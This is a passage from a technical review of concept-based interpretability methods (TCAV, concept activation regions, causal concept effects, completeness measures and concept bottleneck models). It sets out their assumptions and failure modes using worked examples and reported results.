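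With a smaller α, equal to 1/(τ√(s − 1)), a single CAV gives the same expected score as averaging s runs. Under the same assumptions about noise, the score's variance is never larger than that of the averaged runs, and for a neutral concept it is about a third smaller. The smooth score equals the average a user would get by repeating the split over and over around the same pooled CAV, so it removes the random variation from any one split.

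The two recommendations conflict less than they seem to, because Wenkmann and Garreau compare ways of using the yes-or-no count, for which averaging is better. A user who adopts the smooth function can pool the examples, but still needs the comparison with random or shuffled directions.

*α-TCAV* also reports a test on bird photographs with ten attributes and ten species, redrawing each CAV 250 times at 40, 160 and 400 examples. The smooth score that imitates five averaged runs had the lowest variance, and ordinary TCAV from a single CAV had the highest. The variance of every score, including ordinary TCAV, fell as the number of examples grew, so the plateau is not inevitable. Smoothing hardly changed the ranking of the concepts, and its main benefit is a more accurate picture of the uncertainty.

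The bird test also exposed a problem that smoothing cannot solve. Some attributes are common in certain species and rare in others, so a CAV for an attribute may partly represent the species, even when the user estimates its direction very precisely. When the researchers built a reference direction that gave each species equal weight, the share of photographs with positive sensitivity often differed considerably from the share under the ordinary direction.

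### Entangled concepts

Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, studied this kind of error with artificial pictures of coloured, textured shapes, and chose the rule that defined each class. They trained networks on three versions of the data. In the first, every combination of colour, shape and texture was equally likely. In the second, only triangles were red. In the third, red and triangle always occurred together. The CAVs for "red" and "triangle" were unrelated in the first network, slightly similar in the second, and almost the same in the third. CAVs for different colours tended to point away from each other, so the "red" direction also stood for "not blue" and "not green".

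The entanglement also affected the scores. For the class "striped triangles", only "stripes" and "triangle" had high scores across several layers of the first network. In the second network, "red" scored high too, although the class had nothing to do with colour. Nicolson and colleagues consider the score misleading, because the network correctly classified all 2,374 test images that contained a striped triangle and so probably didn't use red.

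That argument is weaker than it looks, because anything red in the second version of the data is a triangle, so a network could treat red as extra evidence for a triangle without making any mistakes. Testing the network on pictures of striped red squares would show whether it does. A user can't tell from the score alone whether the network relies on red or the "red" CAV also partly represents "triangle".

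### Different layers, different answers

If CAVs for "striped" in an earlier and a later layer meant the same thing, adding the first one and running the network forward would have the same result as adding the second one directly. Writing m for the part of the network between the two layers, this means

m(z + v₁) = m(z) + v₂

for the activations z of every input. Ordinary layers break this rule. Suppose a layer replaces negative numbers with zero. Adding 1 to an activation of 3 changes what comes out by 1, while adding 1 to an activation of −3 changes nothing, so no single v₂ fits both. Nicolson and colleagues prove that the equation can hold for all inputs only if m is a linear function plus one that repeats itself at intervals of v₁, which is unlikely in a trained network.

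They measured the mismatch for "striped" in a late layer of ResNet-50. Ordinary CAVs matched across layers better than random directions did, but even optimising v₂ to reduce the mismatch did not eliminate it. They suggest that CAVs in different layers represent different components of the same concept.

The definition is so strict that failing it is weak evidence of a problem. Contradictory scores matter more in practice. In a network trained on the artificial shapes, "cross" had a positive influence on the class "solid red squares" when tested in one layer and a negative influence in the next, even though classifiers could detect shapes with over 93% accuracy in every layer. Across six classes and 16 concepts in ResNet-50, the direction of the influence was positive in half the layers and negative in the other half in 2.1% of cases. In 14% of cases, no more than three quarters of the layers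 gave the same direction. A user who tests a single layer will usually get the majority result, but can't tell when they haven't.

### Position in the picture

The cells of an image network's activation grid correspond roughly to places in the picture, and a CAV has a set of weights for each cell. Nicolson and colleagues compute the length of the CAV's weights in each cell and map the results. When striped objects were spread evenly over the probe pictures, the map averaged over many CAVs was flat. When the stripes were only on the left, the CAV had almost no weight on the right, so it stood for "striped on the left".

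Such a bias can spoil a test when it is accidental, but users can also introduce one deliberately. For a class defined as "striped triangles on the left", CAVs for stripes on the left scored high, while scores for stripes on the right often did not differ significantly from chance. This shows that the network's response to stripes depends on where they are.

Nicolson and colleagues recommend testing several layers, comparing the CAVs of related concepts to see whether their similarities make sense, and drawing the map of weights. They tried this on a ResNet-50 they had trained to detect melanoma. The classifiers for dermatologists' concepts were only 50–65% accurate when trained against random pictures. Accuracy rose to 60–75% when the random pictures were replaced with ones in which a dermatologist had marked the concept as absent. But the CAVs for opposites, such as regular and irregular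 vascular structures, were then often more similar to each other than to any other CAV, probably because both had the same negative pictures. They concluded that neither set of medical CAVs could give meaningful scores.

Many of those scores were consistent across layers and agreed with what doctors would expect. A user who didn't check the accuracy and similarity of the CAVs would have had no reason to doubt these scores.

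### Why a good classifier can point the wrong way

A classifier is trained to separate activations with the concept from activations without it, and the best direction for that can differ from the direction in which the concept changes the activations. Suppose a concept raises the first of two neurons by 1 and leaves the second alone, while the picture's brightness raises both neurons equally. Three pictures without the concept produce activations (1, 1), (3, 3) and (5, 5), and three with it produce (2, 1), (4, 3) and (6, 5).

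The first neuron alone can't separate the sets, because a bright picture without the concept has a higher value than a dark picture with it. Subtracting the second neuron from the first cancels the brightness and separates the sets perfectly, so the classifier with the widest gap has the direction (0.707, −0.707). The negative second entry removes noise and has nothing to do with the concept. The difference between the two sets' averages is (1, 0), which is exactly the concept's effect on the neurons.

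This can change the sign of the sensitivity. For a photograph with gradient (0.5, 1), the sensitivity is 0.5 along the difference of means and −0.35 along the classifier's direction.

In 2025, Frederik Pahde and colleagues proposed the pattern-based CAV, or PatternCAV, as a response. It finds the direction that best tracks how strongly the concept is present, rather than the one that best separates the examples. For yes-or-no labels, *α-TCAV* gives its formula as the difference of means. Wenkmann and Garreau describe its directions as more precise and more robust to noise than a classifier's, although the different methods gave similar CAVs in their experiments. The directions should differ greatly only where neurons share a lot of variation unrelated to the concept. PatternCAV also doesn't correct for bias in the probe dataset. If the striped pictures are brighter on average, the difference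 of means will include brightness.

### When a concept is not one direction

All of these methods assume that a concept corresponds to a single direction. *Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) gives an example where it doesn't. A network that tells tigers, lions, cows and zebras apart has to arrange the four classes so that flat boundaries can separate them, but it doesn't have to put the two striped animals on the same side of any boundary.

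Suppose a layer places zebras at (1, 1), tigers at (−1, −1), lions at (1, −1) and cows at (−1, 1). No straight line separates the striped animals from the plain ones. The difference between the two groups' means gives no direction either, because both means are (0, 0). Yet the layer does distinguish the groups, since each point has only striped or only plain animals.

Crabbé and van der Schaar therefore represent a concept as a region. They use a kernel κ, a function that is large when two points are close together and small when they are far apart. The concept density at a point z is the average of κ between z and the examples with the concept, minus the average of κ between z and the examples without it:

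ρ(z) = mean of κ(z, with) − mean of κ(z, without).

With the kernel exp(−distance²) and one example in each corner, the point (1, 0.5) has an average closeness of 0.39 to the striped animals and 0.06 to the plain ones. The density is the difference, 0.33, so the point belongs to the striped region. Computing this density means comparing each point with every example, so in practice they train a support vector classifier with the same kernel. The classifier needs only some of the examples and can draw curved boundaries. They call the result a concept activation region, or CAR.

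A region has no single direction to step along, so Crabbé and van der Schaar also replace the TCAV score with the TCAR score, which is the share of a class's images whose activations fall inside the region. They report that regions describe the distribution of concepts in a layer more accurately than CAVs, and that TCAR scores agree better with people's concept labels than TCAV scores do. They also used regions to show that a network had learned the grading system for prostate cancer without being taught it.

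But the TCAR score uses neither the gradient nor the part of the network after the cut. If a layer encodes stripes, nearly all zebras will fall inside the striped region, whether or not the zebra logit depends on stripes. We would expect any good stripe detector to agree with human labels, so that agreement isn't evidence about what the network's output depends on. A user who switches from TCAV to TCAR to avoid the limits of a straight line also stops measuring how the output responds to the concept, and instead measures how often the layer detects the concept in examples of the class.

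Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, split a text or image into pieces called tokens and compute separate activations for each, so a concept direction gives one reading per token. In *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) found that most of these readings are poor evidence of whether the concept is present. Even in the best layers of Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct, a model that handles text and images, only about 40% of the tokens that belonged to a concept had readings higher than 98% of the readings from inputs without it. In a photograph of a dog reflected in a car mirror, the direction for "person" responded to the dog.

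The highest readings were much more reliable. Goldberg and colleagues call the tokens with these readings SuperActivators, and detect a concept by looking for readings above a threshold set for that concept. They measured success by F1, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of real occurrences found, and has a maximum of 1. On COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, the method scored 0.83, compared with 0.67 for averaging over all tokens and 0.69 for asking the model directly. The method also did best on the two other photograph collections and three text collections in the main comparison, although it scored only 0.45 on a collection about emotions. Including readings outside the top 5–10% for a concept made detection worse.

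Goldberg and colleagues trace the pattern to attention, the step in which each token takes in information from the others. Some attention units match tokens by their readings along a concept direction and also write along that direction. In such a unit, a token with reading s_i gives each token, including itself, a weight proportional to exp(γ s_i s_j), where s_j is that token's reading and γ is the strength of the match. It then adds λ times the weighted average of all the readings to its own, where λ is a constant. Suppose 98 of 100 tokens have a reading of 0, one has 1 and one has 2, and γ and λ are both 1. After one step, the readings are about 0.03, 1.16 and 2.73. The gap between the two highest readings has grown from 1 to 1.57, while the gap between the second-highest and the rest has grown from 1 to only 1.13.

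If the step repeats enough times, the strongest tokens receive almost all the attention and the relative differences among high readings fade. But the theory predicts that real networks have too few layers for this to happen. Switching off these units also narrowed the gap between the highest readings and the rest more than switching off random units did, which supports the explanation.

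## Does a concept score show what the network uses, and what can it miss?

Suppose a classifier of farm animals gets a TCAV score of 0.95 for the concept "grass" and the class "cow". A user could take this to mean three different things. Grass may be readable, meaning a probe can tell from the activations whether a photograph contains grass. The output may be sensitive to the grass direction, meaning a small step along the CAV raises the cow logit. Or grass may be a cause of the output, meaning that removing only the grass from the photograph would lower the cow logit. TCAV checks readability when it trains the probe, and then measures sensitivity. It doesn't test whether grass is a cause, which is usually what people want to know when they ask whether a network "uses" grass.

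### When grass only looks important

Cows usually stand on grass, so photographs rarely show one without the other. Suppose a layer has two neurons. The first outputs z₁, which is 1 if there is a cow and 0 otherwise. The second outputs 2 if there is grass and 0 otherwise. The cow logit is 2z₁, so grass has no influence on it. A user's pictures of grass all show cows too and produce the activations (1, 2), while the random pictures show neither and produce (0, 0).

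The linear classifier with the widest gap has its boundary at z₁ + 2z₂ = 2.5, which gives the CAV (0.447, 0.894). It detects grass from the activations even in photographs that don't fit the usual pattern. An empty meadow produces (0, 2), on the grass side of the boundary, and a cow on a beach produces (1, 0), on the other side. The gradient of the cow logit is (2, 0) for every photograph, so the sensitivity is always 0.894 and the TCAV score is 1.0. Yet painting out the grass under a cow changes the activations from (1, 2) to (1, 0) and leaves the cow logit at 2.

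The two concepts are entangled, like "red" and "triangle" in Nicolson and colleagues' pictures. The "grass" direction has a small "cow" component, which produces all of the sensitivity. Training on more pictures of the same kind would make the score less variable but would not correct it. The user could correct it by adding the empty meadow to the grass pictures and the cow on the beach to the others, which changes the CAV to (0, 1) and the sensitivity to zero. But the user would have to know that cows are the problem, and in a real network a concept may be entangled with many others.

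### Changing the concept in the input

The direct test for a cause is to change the concept and watch the output. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, define the effect of a concept C on a network f as

CaCE(C, f) = E[f(x) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(x) | do(C = 0)].

Here E is the average over inputs, and f(x) is an output such as the probability of "cow". The expression do(C = 1) means putting the concept into every input and changing nothing else. Without the "do", the formula would compare inputs that already have the concept with inputs that don't. Suppose the network gives every cow picture a probability of 1 and every other picture 0, and cows appear in 80% of the pictures with grass and 10% of those without. The formula without "do" gives 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, but the causal effect of grass is 0.

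The effect also depends on how the concept gets into the input. Pasting the same cut-out dog into every scene may have a different effect from photographing real dogs. The definition also assumes that one concept can change alone, which is impossible if two concepts exclude each other.

Goyal and colleagues tested TCAV on pictures for which they could calculate exactly how much a concept affected the network's output. Each picture contained one red or green bar, and a small network learned to tell whether the bar was horizontal or vertical. In one version of the training data, 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars were green. The network still learned to ignore colour and gave the same answer when the researchers recoloured a bar, but the TCAV score for colour was 1.0.

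They then varied how strongly the concept correlated with the class, and repeated the test on bathroom and shower scenes with an object pasted in.

| Concept | Share of each class with the concept | True effect | Effect estimated from generated pairs | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red bar | 60% and 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.76 |
| Red bar | 99% and 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| Pasted object | 60% and 40% | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.72 |
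| Pasted object | 99% and 1% | 0.69 | 0.65 | 1.00 |

Only part of the table supports Goyal and colleagues' conclusion that TCAV overstates the importance of correlated concepts. A TCAV score of 1.00 is consistent with an effect of 0.58, because the score doesn't measure the size of an effect. The cases where the true effect is zero but the score is far from the neutral 0.5 do support the conclusion, and they show that the grass problem can occur in a trained network, though a very simple one.

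Nobody can set a concept exactly in ordinary photographs, so Goyal and colleagues trained a generative network to produce pairs of images meant to differ only in the concept. They trained it on the classifier's training images and their class and concept labels. One face classifier was trained on data in which 95% of the women and 5% of the men wore glasses. For one face, its predicted probability of "woman" fell from 0.88 to 0.40 when the generator removed the glasses.

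The estimates in the table come from such pairs and are close to the true effects. But the generator learns from the same data and can pick up the same correlations, for example by adding a car whenever it adds a bicycle. Goyal and colleagues therefore suggest checking it with a meaningless concept assigned at random, which should have no effect. On pictures of coloured digits, the estimate for such a concept was 0.003.

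### Restaurant reviews with one thing changed

People can edit text more easily than photographs. For the benchmark *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) took 2,299 restaurant reviews from OpenTable and paid people to rewrite them to change one aspect of the visit and keep everything else the same. The aspects were food, service, ambiance and noise, and each could be positive, negative or not mentioned. A review that praised the lobster and complained about the waiter might become one that complained about both. The result was 15,089 texts. Five people labelled the aspects in each text, and five gave it an overall rating from one to five stars. For 99% of the edits, most of the labellers agreed that the aspect had changed as intended.

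The researchers then trained language networks to predict the star rating. For a review x and its edited version x′, the edit's true effect on the network's output is f(x′) − f(x), where f returns a probability for each rating. An explanation method has to predict this difference without access to x′. Its error is the distance between the predicted and true differences, averaged over all pairs.

When the food changed from bad to good, BERT, a language network widely used at the time, predicted a rating 1.90 stars higher on average. The same change in noise raised the prediction by 0.75 stars. People's own ratings rose by 1.84 and 0.72 stars. The network had learned the aspects' real effects quite well, so there were definite effects for a good explanation method to find.

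The comparison included a deliberately simple baseline, which finds another real review that already has the desired combination of aspects and compares the network's outputs for the two. The other methods were these:

- S-Learner fits a simple model that predicts the network's output from the four aspect labels.
- INLP trains a linear classifier for the concept, removes the direction it finds from the activations, and repeats this until the concept is no longer readable.
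- ConExp takes the average difference in output between reviews with and without the desired value.
- CausaLM retrains the language network so that it loses the concept.
- ConceptSHAP divides the credit for an output among the concepts.

The table gives the errors for BERT. Lower is better, and an error in direction of 1 is what random guessing produces.

| Method | Error in direction | Error in size | Error in both together |
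|---|---|---|---|
| Similar real review | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.81 |
| S-Learner | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| INLP | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| ConExp | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| CausaLM | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| TCAV | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| ConceptSHAP | 1.11 | 0.56 | 1.25 |
| Random guess | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.94 |

Looking up a similar review, which requires no access to the network's internals, was the best method for size and nearly the best for direction. TCAV did no better than chance on direction, and neither it nor ConceptSHAP did noticeably better in the other networks Abraham and colleagues tested.

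This test put TCAV at a disadvantage, though. It used the raw sensitivities, rescaled, instead of the usual count. TCAV also had no information about whether an aspect was changing from bad to good or from good to bad, while ConExp, S-Learner and the baseline did. And each CAV was trained to separate reviews that mention an aspect from reviews that don't. The "food" direction therefore represented whether a review mentions the food, and there is no reason a step along it should raise or lower the rating. INLP also lacked the information about the change, but it removes what a particular review says about the food, so its prediction depends on whether that was praise or criticism. The result is evidence against using sensitivities to predict what an edit will do, but it is weaker evidence about a CAV trained to separate reviews describing good food from reviews describing bad food.

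### Language models that write the edits themselves

Language models can now write such edits on request. Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs*, point out that existing counterfactual methods can measure how one factor affects one prediction but don't show how a model combines concepts across a whole task. They try to show this with a graph whose arrows run from the text to the concepts, between concepts, and from the concepts to the answer.

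The language model under study classifies a set of texts and generates concepts that distinguish its answers from one another. For each text, it then lists the answers that each concept supports. In a description of a patient, "headache" might support both migraine and sinusitis.

Next, the model rewrites the texts, changing one concept at a time. For example, if the model treats a headache that gets worse in the light as a sign of migraine, it has to rewrite the text so that the patient's sensitivity to light no longer points to migraine. The method keeps the new text only if the intended concept has changed and no more than one or two others have. Otherwise, the model gets feedback and up to five more attempts. Each accepted text is the starting point for the next edit, so the collection gains combinations of concepts that were missing from the original texts. A standard algorithm for finding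 causal structure then draws the graph.

Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues applied this to Gemini-2-Flash, Qwen3-14B and gpt-OSS-20b as they diagnosed diseases, judged film reviews and rated the output of other models. The concepts with arrows into a node predicted it better than other sets of concepts did. The concepts were similar across the three models on artificial, highly structured texts, but differed between models on natural texts.

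Nobody knows the true graph, so Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues could test only how well the graphs predict and how stable they are. The model being explained also supplies the concepts, writes the edits and judges whether they succeeded. If it misidentifies what affects its answers, the mistake can affect every step. The concept values come from its answers to questions, not from its activations. The method also assumes that the text affects the answer only through the listed concepts.

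### The same network, explained with different pictures

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) measured how much an explanation depends on the choice of probe dataset. They took one network that recognises 365 kinds of scene and explained it with two public probe datasets, ADE20k and Pascal, in which people had labelled objects and their parts.

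A simple method that predicts the network's answer from concept labels gave different explanations depending on which dataset supplied the labels. With ADE20k, the most important concepts for a hockey arena were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard. With Pascal, they were plaything and road, and "dog" was important for cornfields. Network dissection was used to name 123 neurons, and 60 of them received very different names from the two datasets. One neuron was labelled a pool-table detector with ADE20k and a horse detector with Pascal.

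For TCAV, they trained CAVs for 32 concepts on each dataset and compared the two directions for each concept by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average was about 0.08, and the similarity for "rock" was −0.02. Yet on their own datasets, the CAVs ranked a picture with the concept above one without it about 90% of the time.

Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the datasets differ too much in what they contain. Dogs, for example, appear in 12% of the Pascal pictures and 0.5% of those in ADE20k. They compared the directions and not the TCAV scores, so the scores may have differed less. But two nearly perpendicular directions can't both be the network's one direction for "rock", and a user with only one of the datasets would have seen an accurate probe and no sign of a problem. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a probe dataset that resembles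 the network's training data. This is a good way to find out how the network behaves on such data, but the probe dataset will then also contain correlations found in the training data, such as cows on grass.

### Concepts that are harder to recognise than the class

Explaining "bathroom" by "toilet" and "shower" suggests that the network detects the toilet and the shower and uses them to classify the scene as a bathroom. Ramaswamy and colleagues doubt this. They trained linear probes for the concepts on the activations of a standard image network, and compared how well the probes detected the concepts with how well the scene network recognised its classes. They measured both by average precision, which is high if a classifier ranks pictures with the concept or class above those without it, and adjusted it so that rare and common things could be compared.

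The median score was 37.5% for scene classes and 7.6% for the concepts that researchers normally use to explain them. For a collection of bird photographs, the medians were 65.9% for the species and 2.3% for the concepts. In each of ten scene explanations checked, at least one of the five most important concepts was harder to recognise than the scene itself. For bathrooms, all five were harder. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, compared with 39.9% for "toilet", 18.8% for "shower" and 9.6% for "screen door".

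Some researchers argue that explanations should use only concepts that are easy to learn, because a network that can barely detect showers is unlikely to recognise bathrooms by them. That seems too strict, because weak clues can add up to a strong one. If three independent clues are each right 70% of the time, a majority vote is right 78% of the time. The comparison is also uneven, since the scene network was trained at length on its classes, while only a linear probe was trained to detect each concept. But a poor probe is a good reason to distrust that concept's score.

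### How many concepts can people handle?

Listing more concepts could make an explanation more complete, and network dissection can draw on 1,197. To test how many concepts are useful to people, Ramaswamy and colleagues recruited 125 participants online. Each participant looked at ten pictures and guessed which of four classes the network had chosen for each one. Three groups were given 8, 16 or 32 concepts and ticked the ones they could see in each picture, which produced a score for each class. A fourth group saw no concepts, only ten example pictures for each class.

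| Explanation | Concepts found, of those present | Correct guesses | Median time per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 64.8% | 17.4 seconds |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 63.2% | 27.5 seconds |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 63.6% | 46.2 seconds |
| Example pictures | not applicable | 60.0% | 11.6 seconds |

(For the concept groups, the third column gives how often the class with the highest score was the network's choice.)

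People overlooked more concepts as the list grew. Concepts gave them little advantage over plain examples, which took less time. People could also choose between explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts after seeing how often each explanation matched the network. Of these people, 82% preferred 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and 6% chose 64.

Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that 32 concepts is the upper limit. The evidence for that exact number is weak, because nobody did the recognition task with more than 32 and the accuracy of the guesses hardly changed between 8 and 32. Specialists might also accept longer lists. Still, the study gives no reason to think that hundreds of concepts would help anyone.

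Making concepts easier to read can make the explanation less accurate. *UFO* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used 16 concepts to imitate the outputs of a network that sorts scenes into 16 groups. The average gap between the explanation's outputs and the network's was 1.26 when the concepts could take any value, and 2.95 when they were yes-or-no labels.

### Have the concepts covered everything?

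Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019) warn in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* that several concepts may all score highly and still account for very little of what the network does. They also warn that people tend to choose concepts that confirm what they already believe. They propose a measure, called completeness, of how much of the network's behavior a set of concepts accounts for.

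Recall that h is the part of the network before the cut and g the part after it. Completeness replaces the activations h(x) with a much shorter list v(x), which contains only the readings along the concept directions, with low readings set to zero. A small extra network r is trained to turn this list back into activations, and g then produces an answer from them as usual. If A_c is the best accuracy that g(r(v(x))) can reach, A_f the accuracy of the original network and A_0 the accuracy of random guessing, then

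completeness = (A_c − A_0) / (A_f − A_0).

Suppose a network with four classes is right 90% of the time, and random guessing is right 25% of the time. If predictions from the concept readings alone can reach 77% accuracy, completeness is (0.77 − 0.25) / (0.90 − 0.25) = 0.8. A value of 1 means the concepts are enough to match the network's accuracy, and 0 means predictions from them are no better than guessing.

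Concepts can matter in combination even if none of them matters alone. Yeh and colleagues give the example of a network that computes "exclusive or", answering yes if exactly one of two concepts is present. If each concept is present in half of the inputs, independently of the other, then knowing only one leaves the answer at 50–50, so that concept's completeness is 0. The two concepts together have a completeness of 1.

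TCAV can miss such concepts altogether. If we write the output as c₁ + c₂ − 2c₁c₂, its rate of change with c₁ is 1 − 2c₂, which is +1 when the second concept is absent and −1 when it is present. The second concept is absent in half of the inputs with the answer "yes" and present in the other half, so the TCAV score for the first concept is a neutral 0.5. This is the reverse of the grass example, because changing the concept in the input always changes the answer but the score doesn't reflect that.

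High completeness has its own limits. It shows that the readings contain enough information to get the answers right, not that the network uses the concepts by those names. In the restaurant reviews, the four aspects had a completeness above 0.9 for every network, and the TCAV and ConceptSHAP estimates for the individual aspects were still poor. Because the measure counts correct answers, it also barely registers rare cues. If a network with the accuracies above relies on an unlisted cue in one picture out of a hundred, leaving it out lowers completeness by at most about 0.015. Kůr and colleagues define completeness by how closely the concepts can reproduce the network's outputs, right or wrong, which at least includes its mistakes. (For features extracted without labels, they also derive a limit on this error from how well the features rebuild the activations.)

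### Cues that nobody suspects

The cues that matter most for safety may be ones that no user would think to test. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, mention a network for detecting hip fractures that relied on the type of scanner. They deliberately built networks that relied on similar cues. For a network that estimated age from hand X-rays, they added a hospital tag to every training picture of a child before puberty. In other versions, the cue was a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They counted a network as faulty if adding the cue to other pictures changed its answer to the associated class more than 85% of the time, so they knew that the cue affected the network's answers.

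When the cue itself was tested as a concept, TCAV detected the tag and the stripes but not the blur. It also gave no false positives for networks that didn't use the cue, whereas the saliency maps often highlighted the tag in such networks.

They then tested only medical concepts, as a user unaware of the cue would. A statistical test found no difference between the TCAV scores of the faulty and the sound networks. This doesn't prove that there is none, but the result makes sense. A faulty network still has to rely on the bones in pictures without the tag, so its scores for medical concepts can look normal.

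In a related study, 200 people rated whether they would recommend a network that recognises dog breeds for use, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model before. Only some were told that the network might rely on irrelevant cues.

| What participants saw | Faulty network, no warning | Faulty network, with warning |
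|---|---|---|
| TCAV scores | 3 | 2 |
| Saliency maps | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |

In these median ratings, explanations of every kind made people somewhat more cautious than predictions alone, but only those who had both TCAV scores and a warning rejected the faulty network. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion. Using a different way of comparing explanations, it argues that some may reveal unknown cues, though it doesn't claim this for concept scores in particular.

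A defender of TCAV could reply that it tests specific hypotheses and was never meant to list everything a network uses, so missing a concept nobody tested is not a defect. The results of Adebayo and colleagues support this reply for visible cues, since TCAV found the tag and the stripes when someone tested for them, and it helped participants who had been warned. But because of confounding, TCAV can also give the wrong answer about a concept the user did test. The reply also doesn't help a hospital that receives sensible scores for medical concepts and has to decide whether to use the network. Participants who saw TCAV scores without a warning were in a similar position, and they gave the faulty network a 3.

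## What changes when the user's concepts are built into the network?

A hospital that gets sensible TCAV scores still doesn't know what else its network relies on. It could train a new network as a concept bottleneck model, which bases its answer only on the hospital's own concepts. The idea goes back to at least 2009, but the early versions were less accurate than ordinary neural networks. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) showed that modern versions could compete on accuracy.

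### Concepts first, answer second

A bottleneck model is split into h and g at a layer with one neuron per concept. h turns a photograph into concept values, such as 0.9 for "striped", and g turns those values into class scores. To build one, Koh and colleagues take an ordinary network, resize one layer to match the number of concepts, and train each neuron in that layer to predict the label for its concept. Every training example therefore needs concept labels as well as a class label, though the trained model needs only the photograph.

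Training lowers a loss, a number that grows as predictions get worse. A bottleneck model has one loss for the task and one for each of its k concepts:

total loss = task loss + λ × (loss for concept 1 + … + loss for concept k).

The weight λ sets how much the concepts count compared with the final answer. Joint training lowers the whole sum at once. Sequential training first fits h to the concept labels, then freezes it and fits g to h's predictions. Independent training fits h in the same way but fits g to the true concept labels, then combines the two. Sequential training lets g learn to compensate for h's usual errors, which are absent from the data used to train g independently.

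Koh and colleagues tested all three on two tasks. One was to identify the bird species in each photograph in CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 species, using 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. The other was to grade arthritis in 36,369 knee X-rays from 0 to 3, using ten signs such as bone spurs and narrowed joint space.

| Model | Wrong species | Wrong bird attributes | Typical error in knee grade |
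|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24.0% | 3.4% | 0.435 |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 3.4% | 0.418 |
| Joint | 19.9% | 3.1% | 0.418 |
| Ordinary network | 17.5% | 9.3% (linear probes) | 0.441 |

(The knee figures are root mean square errors, which give large mistakes extra weight.)

The bottleneck did not make predictions of the knee grade less accurate, probably because radiologists use the same ten signs to assign that grade. The sequential model trained on about a quarter of the X-rays did as well as the ordinary network trained on all of them. On the bird images, the joint model's error rate was 2.4 percentage points higher than the ordinary network's, and the other two models' error rates were over 6 points higher.

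The bottleneck models identified species more accurately than the ordinary network when the birds were pasted onto new backgrounds. Each species always appeared against one kind of background in training, and the backgrounds were shuffled for the test. The ordinary network then had an error rate of 63%, compared with 48% for the joint model. Several species share each attribute, so an attribute is harder to confuse with one background. A different list of concepts might not have this advantage.

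### Correcting a concept by hand

Because g receives only the concept values, a user can overwrite one and see how the answer changes. Suppose a model has two concepts, "striped" (s) and "has a mane" (m), and a linear final layer:

zebra logit = 4s + m − 1

horse logit = −2s + 2m.

For an image of a zebra in deep shade, h predicts s = 0.1 and m = 0.9. The zebra logit is 0.4 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.3 and the horse logit is −0.2 + 1.8 = 1.6, so the model classifies the image as "horse". If a user who can make out the stripes sets s to 1, the zebra logit becomes 3.9 and the horse logit becomes −0.2, which changes the classification to "zebra". Any value of s above about 0.32 would also change it.

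Researchers call this an intervention. An ordinary network doesn't allow an equally clean intervention, because a step along a CAV may change other concepts too. Changing the "striped" score shows exactly how the model's answer depends on that score. It doesn't show whether the score depends on stripes, because the user has changed a number inside the model and not the animal in the photograph.

Koh and colleagues simulated an expert by copying the true concept values from the dataset. Correcting two of the ten knee concepts cut the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. For birds, they corrected related attributes together, such as all the wing colours, and had to correct several such groups to get a large gain. Independent models benefited most when many concepts were corrected, because their g had trained on true concept values. In a joint knee model with λ = 0.01, corrections made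 the predicted grades slightly worse, because the concept neurons no longer matched the concepts well.

The bird results are optimistic. To remove noise from the labels, Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the attributes that most of its photographs had, so if most crows in the data have black wings, every crow is labeled black-winged. Correcting an attribute to match these labels therefore reveals some information about the species, and the simulated expert never makes a mistake. The researchers reduced the first problem by correcting only attributes visible in the picture, but they did not test the method with real experts.

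### When a score carries more than its concept

Suppose a joint model has "striped" as its only concept and must tell zebras from tigers. If the concept score conveyed only whether an animal is striped, the model could not do this, since both are. But training can push the score to 0.95 for zebras and 0.75 for tigers. Both values correctly indicate stripes, so the concept loss stays low, and g can tell the animals apart by classifying scores above 0.85 as zebras. Researchers call this leakage. It also makes interventions unreliable. If a user sees that a tiger has scored only 0.75 for stripes and corrects the value to 1, the model classifies the tiger as a zebra.

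Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, found leakage in the knee task by giving models only the tenth of the ten concepts. Predicting the grade from that concept's true value gave a typical error of 0.80. The joint model with the same single concept had an error of 0.44, almost as low as its 0.42 with all ten, so its one neuron carried much more information than the concept. The independent model's error was 0.79, about the same as predicting from the true value.

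Leakage can also happen with sequential training. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) removed every 4 and 5 from a set of handwritten digits, then sequentially trained a model to predict whether a digit was odd or even from two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". Both concepts were false for every remaining picture, so the model should have been right 50% of the time, but it was right 69% of the time. The concept scores varied with how much each picture looked like a 4 or a 5, which gave the model information about the digit's shape that helped it predict odd or even.

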